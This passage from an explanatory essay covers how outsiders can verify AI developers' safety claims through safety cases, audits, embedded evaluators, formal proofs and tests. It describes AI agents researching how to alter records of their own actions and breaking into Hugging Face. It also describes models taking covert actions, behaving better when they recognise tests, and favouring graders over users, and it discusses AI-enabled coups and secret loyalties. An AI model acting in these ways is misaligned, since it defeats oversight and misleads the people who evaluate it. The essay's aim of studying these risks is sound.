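The Index also records that Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model. But when journalists later asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed about 120 children, he said he did not know how the system had been used. He maintained that the use had not crossed the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

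### When intentions differ within a company

The people in a company may want different things. OpenAI's Superalignment researchers asked for computing power to study safety, and the company's leaders refused. When the people who made a promise leave, their successors decide whether to keep it. Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024 at least eight more researchers had left OpenAI after Sutskever and Leike, including the co-founder John Schulman.

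*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argued that a small group, perhaps the leaders of an AI company, could use advanced AI to seize power. Coups normally need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse, but AI systems could do much of those people's work instead. The paper also warned of secret loyalties, where an AI appears to serve its users or a government but really serves one person. If that AI helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, as Thompson's altered compiler passed on its back door.

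If 50 employees could alter a model's training unnoticed, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of abusing that power, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one would. Most of the staff could be well-meaning and unaware of the abuse. The figures are invented, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar were analysing future systems, not reporting something a company had done. Their argument adds a problem to the one Yudkowsky raised, because even a well-meaning developer cannot vouch for every colleague or for whoever runs the company next.

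For AI that can automate research, Anthropic's policy of July 2026 addresses this danger by recommending controls on insiders "up to and including the company’s CEO". This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone. Anthropic itself plans to keep records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by employees and AI systems.

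## 2020 to 2026: checks that do not rest on the developer's word

If a developer's promises and confidence reveal little about its systems, outsiders need evidence they can examine themselves. Since 2020, researchers, companies and governments have proposed providing it through written safety arguments, audits and mathematical proofs. Each reduces the need to trust the developer but requires trust in something else, such as an auditor, a measuring device or a description of the world.

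### Claims that outsiders can check

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) started from the ethical principles that more than 80 AI organisations had published by then. Outsiders could seldom tell whether anyone followed these principles. Brundage and colleagues wrote that air passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the laws, technology and institutions that surround it, rather than its publicity about safety.

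Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to make verifiable claims, which they defined as falsifiable statements that people can support or undermine with evidence and argument. "We take safety seriously" does not qualify. OpenAI's 2023 computing pledge came closer, but outsiders couldn't check it. In one of their ten recommendations, Brundage and colleagues asked at least one AI company to measure in great detail the computing power used in a single project and report whether others could do the same. An auditor with such measurements could have checked the pledge, though the public would then have had to trust the auditor and the measurements instead of OpenAI.

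They also recommended audit trails, which are records of how people built and used a system. Investigators can use these after an accident to work out what went wrong. But the records must be kept where the system can't alter them, since OpenAI's agents had researched how to change the records of their own actions.

Even with better records, verifying a developer's claims may not show whether its models are safe. An auditor could confirm that a developer runs 500 safety tests on every model without learning whether the tests would detect a dangerous one. Brundage and colleagues accepted that people cannot verify every important claim, and were unsure which claims were most important to verify.

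### A small safety case

A safety case connects such claims in a single argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. One common format divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence.

Suppose a developer wants to test a new model's hacking ability for two weeks on computers that are cut off from the internet. A very small safety case for the tests might look like this:

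| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | No agent will be connected to an outside computer for more than one minute |
| Argument | A router blocks all outgoing traffic, and if the block fails, an alarm halts the tests within a minute |
| Evidence for the block | An outside engineer tried to reach the internet from all 40 test computers and failed |
| Evidence for the alarm | Engineers deliberately opened a connection 50 times, and the alarm halted the tests within a minute each time |
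| Assumptions | There are only 40 computers; nobody changes the router's settings; the router has no fault that an agent could exploit; agents can't disable the alarm |

A reviewer can examine each row without knowing how confident the developer is. For example, after 50 successful drills, a reviewer can be 95 per cent confident only that the alarm fails less than about 6 per cent of the time. To establish a failure rate below one in 1,000 with the same confidence, the reviewer would need about 3,000 drills without a failure, or a different kind of evidence.

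The engineer's test would have exposed the open connection in Irregular's exercises, but probably not the unknown faults that OpenAI's agents found. The table covers unknown faults under the assumption that the router has no exploitable fault. A reviewer who asks for evidence for that assumption will find none, and can suggest disconnecting the cable during the tests so that the argument no longer depends on the router.

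The safety story that Coral asked Amber to write down was similar to a safety case, but a safety case adds evidence for each step and a reader other than its author. The reader matters more, because Coral doubted that the exercise would work for people without the security mindset, and a reviewer may have that mindset when the author doesn't. But a safety case can still leave out an assumption that nobody has noticed. For example, if everyone has forgotten that one of the 40 computers also has a wireless card, the table will look just as complete.

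*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. A critic can object that a step in the developer's argument has no evidence, without producing the demonstrated attack that security professionals often demand.

### OpenAI's proposal and a review that found against a developer

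On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Documents written only before release would come too late for some dangers, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that developers could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways as their abilities grow.

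According to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training. If three reviewers each had an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing a serious mistake, at least one would notice it about 88 per cent of the time. But they would all read the same document, so an omission could mislead all three, and they would all work for the company that wanted the training to continue.

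The managers of a training run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. This would give them a personal reason to care about it, which elspood had found to matter more than speeches by a chief executive. Training would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's recommendation of fail-safe defaults, but it wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's tests on 27 June, because staff did respond to the alarm.

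Implementation of these rules had begun by late September, according to IT之家. The rules make OpenAI's reasoning easier to check, but outsiders gain little unless someone independent reads the documents.

Anthropic had already allowed this with its risk reports, which resemble safety cases. In its review of a 2025 pilot report, METR lists the kinds of evidence Anthropic used, including tests of the model's abilities, its behaviour in use, and trials with "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately given a fault so they can study it.

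METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 report on AI research and development, and did not think that part adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the survey's sample size and question framing. Earlier METR research had also found that people's answers to similar surveys were poorly calibrated. METR added that Anthropic's argument overlooked a way in which AI might greatly speed up AI research.

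This is good evidence that outside review can work. Anthropic had published an argument it presumably believed, and a reviewer with access to more information said publicly that the argument was inadequate. The review showed that readers should not accept Anthropic's conclusion on the evidence given, though it did not show that the conclusion was false.

### What an audit needs

An audit goes further than a review because the auditor also looks for evidence the developer did not offer. Brundage and colleagues suggested that audits could be done by a body with government-backed powers to impose penalties, entirely within government, by private expert organisations, or by the company itself, which would publish part of the audit. They thought private auditors should complement government regulation, not replace it.

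Miles Brundage later founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which set out a more detailed plan with four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks on one system, using versions of the model and a limited amount of private information. At the second, they spend at least several months interviewing staff in several departments, reading unredacted safety cases and records of past incidents, and examining the model with its safeguards removed. The highest level uses continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

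The levels are useful because "audit" can otherwise mean almost anything. An auditor who sees only documents the company has chosen must trust it not to have left out the important ones. An auditor who can search the company's records can trust the company less, but still relies on its software to produce those records correctly, which is the problem Thompson raised about compilers.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

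In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to bring independent evaluators into their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions.

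According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have offices, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

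Some security specialists thought the team too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the firm Suzu Labs said "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", although he preferred six to none. Anthropic's search for its own break-ins covered 141,006 test runs. Six people each reading 100 transcripts a day would need 235 working days to finish. They could use AI to search faster, as the Hugging Face investigators did, but they would also have to trust the AI, which might share faults with the model they were studying.

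Outside evaluators may also not be fully independent of the companies they assess. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it relies on companies for access and computing credits. A company that dislikes a report could decline to invite METR back. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture raises a more obvious conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluations and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

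### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors. The assessors' terms differ widely from one another and from METR's at Anthropic. The table also includes SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to model architecture; Anthropic can require redactions |
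| SecureBio, at Anthropic | A chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | Restrictions on talking to staff and using what they say |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Lasts six weeks; no published results on unreleased models |
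| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Results it can't publish will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

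Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months. Apollo negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, readers of a favourable report could not tell whether Apollo had found no problem or had been unable to look.

The terms on interviews are more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. So if an employee describes a problem that left no record, the public can learn of it only if OpenAI agrees to confirm it. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers can at least know that information is missing.

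Critics thought these pilots fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Those messages would have been valuable in the Hugging Face case, because some staff had noticed the agents' behaviour weeks before the company understood it. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

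Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what it covers. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Transluce's published terms support its objection. thezvi called the assessors credible and the investigations valuable, but said that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considered an evaluator's main job.

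By early December 2026, METR was working inside Anthropic, and Transluce had just begun its six weeks at OpenAI, which will end in January 2027. Apollo's four months will run until at least March. Judged by its length, the Transluce pilot is near the first level in *Frontier AI Auditing*. METR's work at Anthropic could reach the second level if it lasts for months and the interviews are broad enough. Outsiders cannot yet compare the assessors' findings with what the companies believed.

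### Voluntary accords and audit laws

Anthropic and OpenAI can end these arrangements because they entered them by choice. The White House accord of September 2026 does not change that. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of six companies signed it, promising among other things to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The companies described these steps as voluntary. A company could satisfy the wording with a brief examination by a firm it chose.

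A law could set how often audits happen and what they cover. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI has asked for a similar federal framework that would override state laws on the same risks. It wanted the government's testing centre to evaluate models and recommend changes, but not to approve or block their release. Under such a system, an audit could reveal a danger that nobody had the power to act on, unless the law gave that power to another body.

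Annual audits may also be too slow for this industry. OpenAI's agents went from leaving their first notes to breaking into Hugging Face in about two months. A yearly audit visit would have had roughly a one in six chance of falling within that period.

Lawsuits don't need a company's consent either, and they can force it to hand over documents that it would not show to an assessor, though usually only after harm has occurred. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, California sued the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

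### Mathematical guarantees

Auditors look for evidence of danger and may miss it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Steve Omohundro, whose chess robot had illustrated how harm can occur without bad intentions. They wanted developers to prove that an AI system meets a stated requirement, using three components:

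- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects the world;
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct.

For a simple invented example, take an AI that controls a pump giving a patient medicine every hour. The world model states that 80 per cent of the medicine in the blood is still there an hour later, and that each milligram adds 0.1 to the blood level:

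next level = 0.8 × current level + 0.1 × dose

The specification is that the level must never exceed 10. Suppose the pump cannot give more than 20 milligrams an hour. If the level is at most 10 now, an hour later it will be at most 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 20, which is also 10. The same reasoning applies to every later hour, so if the patient starts below 10, the level will stay within the limit whatever the AI does.

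Testing could not establish this, because nobody can test every sequence of doses. Of all the substitutes for trust, a proof depends least on the developer's character, because anyone can check it with a small, well-studied program, even if a dishonest developer or an untrustworthy AI supplied it.

The guarantee can fail if the world model is wrong. If a patient with weak kidneys retains 90 per cent of the medicine each hour instead of the assumed 80, a patient at level 10 who receives 20 milligrams will reach 11. The proof is valid, but its assumption about the patient was false. The developer could allow for any patient who retains up to 95 per cent, but the largest safe dose would then fall from 20 milligrams to 5, which may be too little to treat most patients. A guarantee that covers more possibilities often makes the system less useful, the kind of drawback that concerned Christiano.

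Andrew Dickson made the general objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs are about symbols, and that people can't model the physical world or measure its condition accurately enough to prove strong claims about what an AI will do to it. A pump needs only one equation, but a world model for an AI that advises millions of people would have to describe how they respond, and nobody knows how to write that down. The specification would be just as hard to write, because it would have to define harm.

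Dalrymple and colleagues allow a world model to include uncertainty, and a verifier can prove that the chance of harm stays below some limit instead of proving that harm is impossible. Their approach is most convincing for things that people have designed to be predictable, such as computer chips and software. The proof for the seL4 operating system core, for instance, concerns code and not people. A similar proof could strengthen the barrier around a test network, but it would not prove that the AI model inside has good aims.

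### Whether Kerckhoffs's rule carries over

Cryptographers who follow Kerckhoffs avoid relying on secret designs and publish their designs so that strangers can attack them. AI developers could adopt the first practice without the second. For example, a filter that blocks instructions for making weapons should not depend on secrecy, since attackers usually got past the MELON defence without knowing anything about it, but this doesn't settle whether the developer should publish the filter's design.

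AI researchers had been borrowing arguments about publication from computer security, where revealing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that nobody could assume the same of AI research. The balance depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, and whether defenders can find a solution and get people to adopt it.

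When a researcher reveals a flaw in a web browser, its maker can send every user a fix within days. Nobody can send out a fix for a published method of generating persuasive fake messages, because it exploits how people judge what they read. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger when AI research exposes weaknesses in people or institutions than when it exposes a fault in a developer's own safeguard, which the developer can often repair.

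Anthropic's arrangement with METR is a compromise in which a few trusted outsiders see what the public cannot. It avoids giving information to attackers but loses much of the benefit of open design. Castryck and Decru broke SIKE with an old theorem that few cryptographers had studied, and a company choosing six reviewers would probably not have invited them. Private access is reasonable where publication would be dangerous, but where publication would only be embarrassing or commercially awkward, the developer gives up useful scrutiny for little gain in safety.

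### When a model recognises the test

AI models also differ from ciphers in that they can notice when somebody is testing them, an ability called evaluation awareness. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is, whether or not anyone intended this.

In a September 2025 study, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. In 26 kinds of test not used in training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the researchers also found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested, so they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

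Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. It will misbehave in only 1 per cent of tests. Running 10,000 tests would measure that rate precisely, but it would still be a tenth of the rate in real tasks. If the developer then trained the model until the test rate reached zero, the training might have removed the bad behaviour or taught the model to recognise the remaining tests.

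Models can already distinguish tests from real use fairly well. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from both. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo had declined to give a formal verdict on the model. The model had remarked so often on being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments.

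Apollo Research says its later joint work with OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what they think a grader wants over what users ask for. Such a model would tend to do well in any test whose grader it could identify. Mistaking a real setting for a test can also be dangerous, as when Claude Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation.

Kerckhoffs advised that keys should be easy to change, and developers can partly apply this to test questions by keeping them secret and writing new ones once a model has seen them. But models may recognise tests by features that many tests share, such as an unlikely story or a conveniently placed temptation, and replacing the questions doesn't remove those features. Publishing a testing method may also help later models recognise it if the description ends up in their training data.

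Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much beyond the test's specific settings. One alternative is to examine what models do in real work. One of the four questions in Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is whether models have tried to undermine the controls on them during the company's internal use. A model doing a real task has no test to recognise, though it may still behave well because it expects somebody to read its records. Assessors can collect this evidence only after the model has started work, and only if the developer lets them see the records.
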